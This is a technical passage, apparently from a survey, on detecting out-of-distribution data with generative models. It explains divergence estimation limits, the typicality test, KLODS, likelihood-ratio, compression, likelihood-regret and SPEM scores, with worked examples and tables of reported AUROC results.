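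Merging categories is one remedy. If the analyst groups the 600 die rolls into low faces and high faces, the counts are 270 and 330. G is 6.0, above the 5 percent cutoff of 3.84 for two categories, so the rolls that passed the six-category test now fail. Grouping them into odd and even faces gives counts of 290 and 310 and a G of 0.7, so they pass. Merging makes the test more sensitive to changes between groups and insensitive to changes within them. The analyst has to choose the groups before seeing the batch, because almost any batch will look unusual under some grouping.

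Unnikrishnan and colleagues generalise this idea by limiting the alternatives to a family with a fixed number of adjustable parameters. The variance of the statistic then grows with the number of parameters instead of the number of categories. The test works well if the family includes something close to the actual anomaly.

### Estimating the divergence without counts

For continuous data, the distance to the nearest neighbour can replace a count. The method first draws a sample from the model, about as large as the batch. For each input in the batch, let r be the distance to its nearest neighbour in the batch and s the distance to its nearest neighbour in the model's sample. In d dimensions, density is roughly inversely proportional to this distance raised to the power d, so the average of d × ln(s/r) over the batch estimates the divergence, apart from a small correction for the sample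 sizes.

In one dimension, an input with r = 0.01 and s = 0.05 contributes ln 5, or 1.61 nats. In 3,072 dimensions, a 1 percent error in s/r changes the contribution by about 31 nats. Zhang and colleagues considered using existing divergence estimators to compare latent vectors with a prior, but judged them hard to apply to small samples in high dimensions.

Variational estimates turn the problem into a search for a function. For any bounded function f,

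KL(Q||P) ≥ average of f over Q − ln(average of e^f over P)

The two sides are equal when f(x) is log(q(x)/p(x)). For example, let Q be the die that always lands on six, P the fair die, and f 5 for a six and 0 for any other face. The average of f over Q is 5. The average of e^f over P is (5 + 148.4)/6 = 25.6, whose logarithm is 3.24. The bound is therefore 5 − 3.24 = 1.76 nats, close to the true divergence of 1.79. In practice, f is often a neural network trained to raise the bound.

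The error comes from estimating the average over P from a sample. Six rolls of a fair die contain no six about a third of the time. When that happens, the sample average of e^f is 1 and the estimate is 5 nats, nearly three times the true divergence. A flexible network can push the estimate far above the true value because e^f can be very large for outcomes too rare to appear in the sample.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no estimator can avoid this without further assumptions. Suppose distribution A is known exactly and distribution B is known only from N draws. Any method that gives a lower bound on KL(A||B), and is right with high confidence for every possible A and B, will almost never report a bound above ln N.

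The proof uses a distribution B′ that draws from A with probability 1/N and from B otherwise. No outcome is more than N times as probable under A as under B′, so KL(A||B′) is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, all N draws from B′ come from B. A method that often reported more than ln N for draws from B would therefore also report more than ln N too often for draws from B′, where that answer is wrong.

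*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit for two distributions that are both known only from samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof behind MINE, a popular neural estimator whose developers had claimed that a moderate number of samples would be enough.

The limit is severe for images. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it is about ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, but published likelihoods imply a divergence of at least 700 nats from SVHN to a CIFAR-10 model. Certifying 700 nats from samples alone would take about 10^304 images.

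In KL(incoming||normal), the normal distribution takes the place of B, so the limit applies when samples are the only information about normal data. It does not apply when a fitted model gives exact probabilities. Suppose the model assigns a region a probability of e^−100, and 1,000 incoming inputs all fall in it. With 95 percent confidence, the source of those inputs puts at least 99.7 percent of its probability there, so its divergence from the model is more than 99 nats. This result requires choosing the region before seeing the inputs. It also applies only to divergence from the model, and the model may differ from the normal source.

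A detector seldom needs to estimate the size of the divergence. It usually needs only evidence that the divergence is not zero, which one well-chosen property of the batch may provide.

### The typical set

The typicality test uses the average log-likelihood as this property and flags values that are too high as well as too low. It relies on the typical set, which is the set of all batches of a given size whose average negative log-likelihood is within a small margin ε of the distribution's entropy. As the batch size grows, the probability that a batch drawn from the distribution belongs to this set approaches one.

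For a Gaussian in d dimensions with standard deviation σ in each, a single input's negative log-likelihood differs from the entropy by

½ × (squared distance from the centre / σ² − d)

This is zero at a distance of σ√d from the centre, so the typical set is a thin shell with that radius. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 1, the radius is 55.4, and about 95 percent of draws lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre. The log density is 1,536 nats higher at the centre than on the shell, but draws almost never land there.

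In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the negative log-likelihood of normal draws has a standard deviation of 7.1 nats. The shrunken source's average is more than five standard deviations below the average for normal draws, and the stretched source's is far above it, so a two-sided test detects both.

### The typicality test step by step

Neural models have no simple formula for their entropy or for the width of the typical set, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate both from normal data:

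1. Train the model and keep some normal data aside for validation.
2. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training set, and use this as the estimate of entropy.
3. Draw many batches of size M from the validation data, with replacement. For each one, record the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and the training average. The experiments used 50 such batches.
4. Set the threshold at a high percentile of these differences, such as the 99th.
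5. Flag a new batch of size M if its difference exceeds the threshold.

Samples from the model would give a more direct estimate of its entropy in step 2, but they worked worse than training data. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the test was run on batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in varied typefaces, and it flagged every batch when it used training data but none when it used samples. Both the reference value and the threshold therefore come from normal data, which gives the test some protection against an inaccurate model.

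The table shows the fraction of OOD batches that the test flagged. It flagged at most 5 percent of normal batches in these experiments.

| Model and training data | Incoming data | Batch of 2 | Batch of 10 | Batch of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
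| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The SVHN house numbers to which a CIFAR-10 model assigns higher likelihood than its own data are easy to detect in batches of ten, but much harder to detect one at a time. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) lists an earlier AUROC of 0.46 for the typicality test on single images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, slightly worse than guessing. It reports an AUROC of 0.74 when the test is applied to a diffusion model that builds images from coarse to fine.

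### When the averages are equal

With a VAE, the test flagged nearly every NotMNIST batch, but with a PixelCNN it flagged almost none, because the PixelCNN gives NotMNIST and FashionMNIST nearly identical distributions of likelihood. Larger batches do not help, because as a batch grows, its average negative log-likelihood approaches the divergence from the source to the model plus the entropy of the source. If this sum is the same for the normal and incoming sources, the test cannot distinguish them.

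The sources can still be far apart. For example, let the model again be a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and let the incoming source have variance 1.5 in half of the dimensions and 0.5 in the rest. The average squared distance from the centre is unchanged, so the average negative log-likelihood is still 141.9 nats, but the divergence from the model is 7.2 nats. Testing the two halves separately would easily reveal the change.

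Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of likelihoods instead of the average. It failed on the PixelCNN too, flagging at most 1 percent of NotMNIST batches. A method that used the gradient of the log-likelihood at each pixel flagged every NotMNIST batch of ten, so the model contained useful information that the likelihoods alone did not. But it flagged only 27 percent of MNIST batches of that size, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

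Similar photographs caused the same problem. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20 percent of batches from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, even with 150 images per batch. The likelihoods of the two sets overlap, which is enough to explain the result. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute it to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two sets have no classes in common. With a model trained on the CelebA faces, CIFAR-10 images were closer to the training average than unseen faces were, so no threshold could flag the photographs without also flagging the faces.

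Zhang and colleagues showed that such overlaps are easy to create. Doubling the contrast of SVHN images spreads out their pixel values and lowers their likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model to match that of CIFAR-10 images. The typicality test then fails to detect the SVHN images, even though they still show the same digits.

They also defeated tests based on distance in the latent space. They rescaled the latent vector of each OOD image to the radius of the prior's typical shell and decoded it. The decoded images were still legible digits and letters. The direction of a latent vector also matters, so a vector of the right length can still represent an image unlike the training data.

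### KLODS: comparing latent vectors with the prior

Zhang and colleagues propose KLODS, a method that uses the latent vectors' directions as well as their lengths. Because a flow preserves KL divergence, KLODS fits a Gaussian to a batch's latent vectors and computes that Gaussian's divergence from the prior, using the formula given earlier for the representation-to-prior score.

The fit does not work for small batches without a further step. Each latent vector has 768 values, but a batch of five vectors varies in at most four directions around its mean. The determinant of the batch's covariance matrix is therefore zero, and the score is infinite because it includes minus the logarithm of this determinant.

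KLODS therefore splits each latent vector into shorter ones. The 768 values form 48 channels, each a 4 by 4 grid, so one image supplies 48 vectors of 16 values and five images supply 240. If the original vector follows a standard Gaussian, so does every piece. The method fits a single 16-dimensional Gaussian to all the pieces, applies the same formula, and flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold.

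Splitting into 16 vectors of 48 values worked less well, especially for small batches. Zhang and colleagues found that neighbouring grid positions in the latent vectors of OOD images tend to be correlated, in a similar pattern across channels. Pooling whole channels preserves this pattern.

The score is closely related to the G-test, because multiplying it by twice the number of vectors gives the likelihood-ratio statistic for a fitted Gaussian against a standard one. The score also has the same upward bias. If the vectors were independent draws from the prior, the score would average about 0.32 nats for five images and 1.8 nats for one, although the true divergence is zero. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with scores for normal batches of the same size.

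The table gives AUROCs for batches of five images, all with Glow models.

| Training data | Incoming data | KLODS | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, contrast doubled | 1.000 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA, contrast cut to 0.3 | 0.843 | 0.284 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.900 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, contrast cut to 0.3 | 0.720 | 0.409 |
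| SVHN | CIFAR-10, contrast cut to 0.12 | 0.970 | 0.316 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.072 |

KLODS does much better than the typicality test when the likelihoods overlap. On the unaltered images in the CIFAR-10 rows, the typicality test is slightly better for SVHN and CelebA and clearly better for ImageNet. Doubling the contrast made SVHN images easier for KLODS to detect, and reducing it made CelebA and ImageNet images harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues warn that the CelebA comparison may be unfair to the typicality test, because their model gave different likelihoods to training and test faces.

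KLODS still had difficulty detecting CIFAR-100 with a model trained on CIFAR-10, reaching an AUROC of only about 0.70 with 200 images per batch. Zhang and colleagues blame the model, which does not generate recognisable images, and argue that a detector cannot be expected to succeed with it. Two of their other results suggest that the score also contributes to the problem. A different statistic, the spread of the correlations between latent values, exceeded 0.90 with 250 images. A VAE, scored with the same Gaussian formula but without splitting, reached 0.98 with 150 images, although the theory behind KLODS does not cover VAEs.

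The method can also score a single image, using its 48 short vectors. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.826 for SVHN, 0.852 for CelebA and 0.541 for CIFAR-100. With a model trained on SVHN, it was 0.989 for CIFAR-10, but fell to 0.725 when the contrast was reduced to 0.12.

### Does the theory guarantee a large score?

Zhang and colleagues present KLODS as a detection method with a divergence guarantee. They argue that if the OOD data are far from the normal data, and the normal data's latent vectors are close to the prior, then the OOD latent vectors must be far from the prior.

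This is valid for true distances, which the theorem assumes, because they obey the triangle inequality. KL divergence does not. Suppose the model is the earlier one, which is perfect except that it puts 1 percent of its probability on images the normal source never produces. The divergence from the normal source to this model is 0.01 nats. Suppose also that the incoming source produces exactly those images, in the same proportions. The divergence from the incoming source to the normal source is then infinite, but the divergence from the incoming source to the model is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

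Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, is a true distance. In this example it is 1 between the two sources and 0.99 between the incoming source and the model, so the theorem holds. But a total variation distance near its maximum can occur with a KL divergence of only a few nats, which is very small for an image with thousands of values.

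Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to KL divergence, so they assume that the normal latent vectors and the prior are nearly identical and that one can replace the other in the formula. They also prove a weaker form of the triangle inequality for Gaussians. To support its use, they ran normality tests on 2,000 inputs from each dataset and found no significant departure for the normal data. This is weak evidence of a close match in 768 dimensions, and the example above shows how much a stray 1 percent can matter.

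The implementation also departs from the theory by using only part of the flow's output. The full flow maps each image's 3,072 values to 3,072 latent values, but KLODS uses only the 768 from the last stage. The map from an image to those 768 values is not invertible, so it can reduce the divergence, and a difference confined to the other 2,304 values would not affect the score.

The Gaussian fit also discards information, because it uses only the mean and covariance. Latent values chosen independently at random from +1 and −1 would score zero in a large batch, although they look nothing like Gaussian noise. Pooling the channels can likewise hide differences between them. With enough data, all of these simplifications can only lower the score. A score far above those of normal batches is therefore good evidence of a different source, but an ordinary score does not show that the source is normal.

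### Probabilistic circuits

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a more recent batch test that uses a different kind of model to get more than one number from each input. The model is a probabilistic circuit, which builds a distribution over many variables from simple distributions over single ones. Product nodes multiply distributions over separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same group. Every node gives a probability for some subset of the variables, and the top node gives the probability of the whole input.

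For each input, the method records the probabilities at a chosen set of nodes as a vector. It averages these vectors over the batch and measures the straight-line distance from this average to the one the circuit predicts. Bhumika K and colleagues call this distance the hierarchical likelihood distance.

It is a pseudo-metric, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero for two different distributions. For example, a circuit for a single fair coin has only one node, which gives probability 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails. The average is therefore 0.5 for any incoming coin, even a two-headed one, and the distance is always zero. More nodes make such coincidences less likely but don't rule them out.

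The test's main practical advantage is that it needs no normal data after training. For suitably structured circuits with discrete variables, one can compute the expected vector and its covariance exactly. These give the approximate distance to expect for a batch of a given size drawn from the circuit, which is used to set the threshold.

Bhumika K and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tabular data, including census records and sensor readings. In each experiment, one class was normal and another was OOD. The table gives average results at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the methods they compared, uses a similarity function to measure the difference between two samples.

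| Measure | Batch size | Circuit distance | Maximum mean discrepancy | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD batches flagged | 1 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.119 |
| OOD batches flagged | 10 | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.352 |
| OOD batches flagged | 100 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.608 |
| Normal batches flagged | 100 | 0.086 | 0.166 | 0.091 |
| Normal batches flagged | 1,000 | 0.178 | 0.807 | 0.753 |

The circuit distance is useless for single inputs, but it outperforms the typicality test by the time batches reach ten inputs. It is only slightly better at detection than maximum mean discrepancy. The 0.716 figure warrants some caution because the same paper's comparison of node types gives 0.369 for what appears to be the same set-up.

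The high false-alarm rates of the other two methods are partly due to the experiment's design. Both had to use samples from the circuit as their reference, whereas the original typicality test uses real normal data. Any difference between the circuit and the normal data could therefore cause false alarms, and larger batches made that difference easier to detect.

The circuit distance has the same weakness. In the tabular experiments, its false-alarm rate stayed between 5.9 and 6.7 percent on batches drawn from the circuit itself. On real handwritten digits from MNIST, reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, the rate rose to 17.8 percent for batches of 1,000. At the full 28 by 28 pixels, where an accurate model is harder to fit, the rate reached 82.3 percent.

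## Scoring a single input

A single roll of six is not enough to tell whether a die is fair or always lands on six. The divergence from a fair-die model is zero in the first case and 1.79 nats in the second. *WAIC, but Why?* notes that a public service has to try to compare two distributions from a single sample when each anonymous user sends only one request, though it concedes that the problem may seem ill-posed.

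A score for one input therefore needs an assumption about what else could have produced it. A second model, the reference R, can supply that assumption.

### What the likelihood ratio measures

For any input x, the log-likelihood ratio of the model P to the reference R is log [p(x)/r(x)]. Its average over inputs from a source Q is

average of log [p(x)/r(x)] = average of log [q(x)/r(x)] − average of log [q(x)/p(x)] = KL(Q||R) − KL(Q||P)

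Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use this result to explain why ratio methods succeed where likelihood fails. Each model's average log-likelihood contains the entropy of Q, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The ratio also does not depend on units of measurement, because changing units multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Reversing the sign of the log-likelihood ratio log [p(x)/r(x)] gives an anomaly score, log [r(x)/p(x)]. Its average over inputs from the source Q is KL(Q||P) − KL(Q||R), which measures how much closer Q is to the reference R than to the model P, not how far Q is from P.

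Let P be a fair die again, and suppose the analyst suspects that it is loaded towards six. The first reference in the table gives six a probability of 1/2 and each other face 1/10. The second reference swaps the probabilities of one and six.

| Reference | Score for rolling a six | Average score, fair die | Average score, die that always lands on six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours six | 1.10 | −0.24 | 1.10 |
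| Favours one | −0.51 | −0.24 | −0.51 |

With the first reference, the loaded die has the higher average score, and the AUROC for single rolls is 0.92. It falls short of 1 because a fair die also lands on six a sixth of the time. With the second reference, the loaded die scores as more normal than the fair one, and the AUROC falls to 0.42. This is worse than using likelihood alone, without a reference, which would give 0.5.

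If P matches the normal source D perfectly, the ratio ranks the two sources correctly on average whenever

KL(Q||R) < KL(Q||P) + KL(D||R)

The right-hand side is 1.79 + 0.24 = 2.03 nats for both references, while the left-hand side is 0.69 nats for the first and 2.30 for the second. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a stricter but simpler condition, that R should be at least roughly as close to the incoming source as to the normal one. Nobody can check either condition before anomalies arrive.

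The best-known references date from 2019 and 2020. Their original results are now history, but researchers still use the methods as baselines.

### A background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat each input as having two parts: a background part, which follows general statistics of the data, and a semantic part, with patterns specific to the normal data. They assume the two parts are independent, so the likelihood is the product of a background factor and a semantic factor. If P and R predict the background equally well, the background factor cancels in the ratio.

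Their reference model has the same architecture as P, but they train it on damaged copies of the normal data. At each position, with probability μ, they replace the value with a different one chosen at random. This destroys much of the semantic pattern but leaves the general statistics. Values of μ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked well, sometimes with an added penalty on large network weights.

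A simplified calculation shows the intended effect. Suppose both models assign a probability of 0.9 to each black background pixel. For each pixel of a shirt, P assigns 0.1 and R assigns 0.05. Both assign 0.05 to each pixel of a handwritten stroke, which is unlike the training data of either model. In images of 784 pixels, a shirt that covers 384 has a log-likelihood of −926 nats under P, and a digit that covers 134 has −470. The digit has the higher likelihood because more of its image is black. The log ratio of P to R is 266 nats for the shirt and zero for the digit, so it correctly ranks the shirt higher.

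Ren and colleagues found much the same pattern with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, trained on FashionMNIST. The share of black pixels in an image correlated with its likelihood at 0.85. The log ratios of MNIST digits clustered around zero, while those of clothing images were mostly positive. The AUROC rose from 0.089 for likelihood to 0.994 for the ratio. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.095 to about 0.93.

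The gain was smaller on DNA fragments of 250 letters. The normal data came from ten known classes of bacteria, and the OOD data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. A fragment's likelihood depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which varies between bacteria but does not identify them. The ratio removed most of this dependence and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755.

The method needs some knowledge of anomalies to tune μ and the weight penalty. Ren and colleagues tuned them on other OOD data: NotMNIST letters for the clothing test, greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the house-number test, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA test. They add that simulated anomalies can also be used.

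One of their baselines, a classifier trained to tell normal inputs from damaged ones, raises a doubt about why the ratio works. A perfect classifier of this kind would compute the same likelihood ratio, but theirs reached only 0.455 on clothing against digits. Digits resemble neither the normal images nor the damaged ones, so training does little to determine how either method scores them. The background model's success may therefore depend on how a particular pair of networks extrapolates. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that the likelihood ratio failed on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in its own experiments, and suggests that a different model might have done better.

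### Compressed file size

A lossless image compressor can also act as a reference, and it needs no training. A file of b bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−b, so a compressor implicitly gives every image a probability. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, define the score

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

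where L(x) is the compressed size in bits and both terms are divided by the number of pixel values. Suppose a photograph costs 3.4 bits per value under the model and 4.4 in the compressor, while a house number costs 2.4 and 2.9. The scores are −1.0 and −0.5, so the house number is the more suspicious image despite its higher likelihood.

Serrà and colleagues chose this reference after finding that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across a dozen datasets was between −0.90 and −0.96. In a controlled test, they made images of random noise simpler by averaging the noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose at every step. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compressed size alone had an AUROC of 0.077, close to the 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified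 Flow* (2026) reports the same bias towards simple images in rectified flows, a newer kind of model that turns noise into images by following a learned differential equation.

The corrected score, computed with Glow and the FLIF compressor, raised the AUROC to 0.950 for SVHN, from 0.621 to 0.863 for CelebA, and from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-100 figure is probably too high, because Serrà and colleagues took their normal images from the training set. When they scored unseen CIFAR-10 images as if they were OOD, the AUROC was 0.618, although it should have been 0.5. Part of the CIFAR-100 result may therefore come from the difference between images the model trained on and images it did not. With PixelCNN++, the same check gave 0.514, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was only 0.535.

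The AUROC also depends on the choice of compressor. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three at 0.974 and PNG the worst at 0.787.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that both references could fail badly with variational autoencoders. Their own score uses the autoencoder's encoder, in four steps:

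1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the input with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder to raise the ELBO for this input alone.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second. A large improvement, or regret, suggests an OOD input.

Xiao and colleagues interpret the regret as a log-likelihood ratio between the best configuration for one input and the best for the whole training set. The ELBO gives a more exact interpretation. The input's true log-likelihood doesn't change while the decoder is fixed, so the regret is how much the adjustment reduces the encoder's error. If that error falls from 5 nats to 1, the regret is 4 nats. The experiments use a tighter lower bound than the ELBO, but the same reasoning applies.

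The log-likelihood cancels for every input, not just on average, so regret measures how badly the encoder handles an input, whether or not the input is probable. But the identity for R does not directly apply, because the adjusted encoder differs for each input and there is therefore no fixed reference model.

The table gives AUROCs for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

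| Incoming data | Likelihood | Compression (PNG) | Background ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Single-colour images | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.974 |

Regret is the only one of the four scores without a severe failure, although compression does better on SVHN. Compression fails on noise because a VAE's likelihoods cover a narrow range. Noise needs only 1.86 more bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images under the VAE, compared with 5.33 more under Glow. Noise barely compresses, so subtracting its file size overcorrects. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the background ratio fails because it needs accurate predictions for single pixels, and a VAE's narrow latent space smooths out that detail.

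The adjustment must be limited to the encoder. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the decoder instead, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.212, because a decoder can learn to reproduce any single image. Computing the score adds up to 0.3 seconds per image. The score can also do slightly worse than plain likelihood where likelihood already works. For a VAE trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, *Likelihood Regret* reports an AUROC of 0.924 for regret and 0.982 for likelihood.

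A VAE with several layers of latent variables can provide its own reference. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) scores an input by the ratio of the usual bound on the likelihood to one that relies on the higher, more abstract layers. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, this ratio had an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.083 for the usual bound.

### The autoencoder's KL term

A VAE already computes a KL divergence for each input, from the encoder's posterior to the prior. For a Gaussian posterior with mean m and variance v in each latent dimension, and a standard Gaussian prior, it is the sum over dimensions of

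½ × (m² + v − 1 − ln v)

A dimension with v = 0.1 contributes 0.70 nats if m = 0 and 5.20 nats if m = 3. A dimension with m = 0 and v = 1 contributes nothing, because its posterior equals the prior.

The score therefore misses any feature that the encoder ignores, and any anomaly that the encoder places near the centre of the prior. Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019) argue in *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* that the second problem is to be expected, because training pulls the posterior of every normal input towards the prior but does nothing to keep unfamiliar inputs away from it.

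In one test of VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as the OOD data, the results depended on the distribution that the decoder used for each pixel. With a Bernoulli distribution, the AUROC was 0.61 for the KL term and 0.46 for the full ELBO. With a Gaussian, it was 0.26 for the KL term and 0.98 for the ELBO. *WAIC, but Why?* reports 0.871 for the KL term on the same pair of datasets, but only 0.586 for clothing turned upside down. Zimmerer and colleagues raised the AUROC for one held-out clothing class to 0.82 by tuning one setting on annotated anomalies, so tuning accounts for some of this variation.

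Csiszárik and colleagues propose showing the encoder a second dataset during training and pushing that dataset's latent vectors towards a different prior, far from the one used for the normal data. This raised the KL term's AUROC to 1.00 in both cases above. It helps less when the second dataset is unlike the anomalies. With handwritten letters as normal data, digits as anomalies and clothing as the second dataset, the ELBO's AUROC was no better than 0.58.

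Researchers still add the KL term to a reconstruction score. *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) scores each choice a person makes by how improbable its reconstruction is, plus the KL term. A person's score is the average over their choices, plus a second KL term for how far their tastes are from the population's. The score for a choice has the same two parts as a negative ELBO, so the entropy of the source can distort it in the same way as it distorts likelihood.

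A diffusion model can supply the prior instead, in which case the divergence accumulates over the steps from noise to image. Kheirandish and colleagues found that the step matters as well as the location in the image. Image blocks with an artefact, unlike normal blocks, showed a bump in the divergence about 30 percent of the way from clean image to noise, but summing over all the steps hid this bump.

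### WAIC and its failed replication

WAIC, the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, uses several separately trained models instead of a reference. The score is the average log-likelihood across the models minus the variance of the log-likelihood, so it penalises inputs to which the models assign very different likelihoods.

*WAIC, but Why?* reports an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting SVHN with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.075 for a single model's likelihood. It also argues that the score should not have worked, because, like plain likelihood, it favours the centre of a Gaussian over its typical set.

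Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result with five Glow models. Their SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or exceeded them. They tried the original optimiser and stopping rule, but neither changed the outcome. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.06 for the same pair. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, compared with the original 0.766, which came from a different type of model. The original result may depend on some undocumented detail of training, so it is risky to rely on WAIC without testing it on one's own models.

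### SPEM

Kim and Yoon take a different approach. Instead of cancelling the entropy of the incoming data, they raise it. Their experiment with noise on SVHN images brought the AUROC close to 1, and they also derive a guarantee for it. In d dimensions, adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a source Q gives it an entropy of at least

(d/2) × ln(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²)

The average log-likelihood advantage of normal data over an anomalous source is at least the source's entropy minus both the entropy of the normal data and the divergence from the normal data to the model. For the shrunken Gaussian in 100 dimensions, with noise of variance 3.75, this lower limit is 69 nats. The actual advantage is 150 nats, because the limit leaves out the divergence from the noisy source to the model.

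Another experiment shows that this omitted term matters. Kim and Yoon used pure Gaussian noise of varying strength as the OOD data. The AUROC rose at about the same low noise levels for Glow models trained on CelebA and SVHN, but at higher levels for one trained on CIFAR-10, although Kim and Yoon consider the entropies of CelebA and CIFAR-10 comparable. They conclude that entropy alone cannot explain how sensitive a model is to noise.

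The SVHN experiment is not a detector, because it adds noise only to images already known to be OOD. Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM) replaces that knowledge with a measure of similarity:

1. Train a flow on the normal images.
2. Pass the normal training images through ResNet-152, a network already trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting feature vectors, with unusually large values clipped.
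3. For a new image, find λ, the highest cosine similarity between its feature vector and any stored one. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they match.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation α(1 − λ) to the pixels. The main experiments use α = 0.4.
5. Compute the flow's likelihood for the noisy image, and flag the image if it is low.

An image with λ = 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with λ = 0.75 gets 0.1.

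Kim and Yoon compared SPEM with other scores on ten pairs of datasets, using ResFlow as the model. They also tested two reduced versions of SPEM. The noise-only version discards the image after step 3 and gives the flow only noise of the chosen strength, with α = 0.1. The similarity-only version uses λ as the score, without a flow. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Normal data | Incoming data | Likelihood | Compression (PNG) | Background ratio | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
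|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
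| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compression and the background ratio detect anomalies better than the likelihood on some pairs of datasets and much worse on others. With MNIST as the normal data, the likelihood detects clothing almost perfectly, but compression scores only 0.34 and the ratio 0.09.

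These failures depend on the flow as well as the data. Replacing ResFlow with Glow raised compression to 0.971 and the ratio to 0.988 on MNIST against FashionMNIST, but lowered them to 0.527 and 0.108 on SVHN against CIFAR-10. A reference that works with one model may therefore fail with another trained on the same images.

The comparison may also understate both methods. Kim and Yoon used PNG, which was the weakest of Serrà and colleagues' three compressors on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Kim and Yoon fixed the damage rate at 0.2 for every pair, whereas Ren and colleagues tuned it.

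### How much the flow contributes

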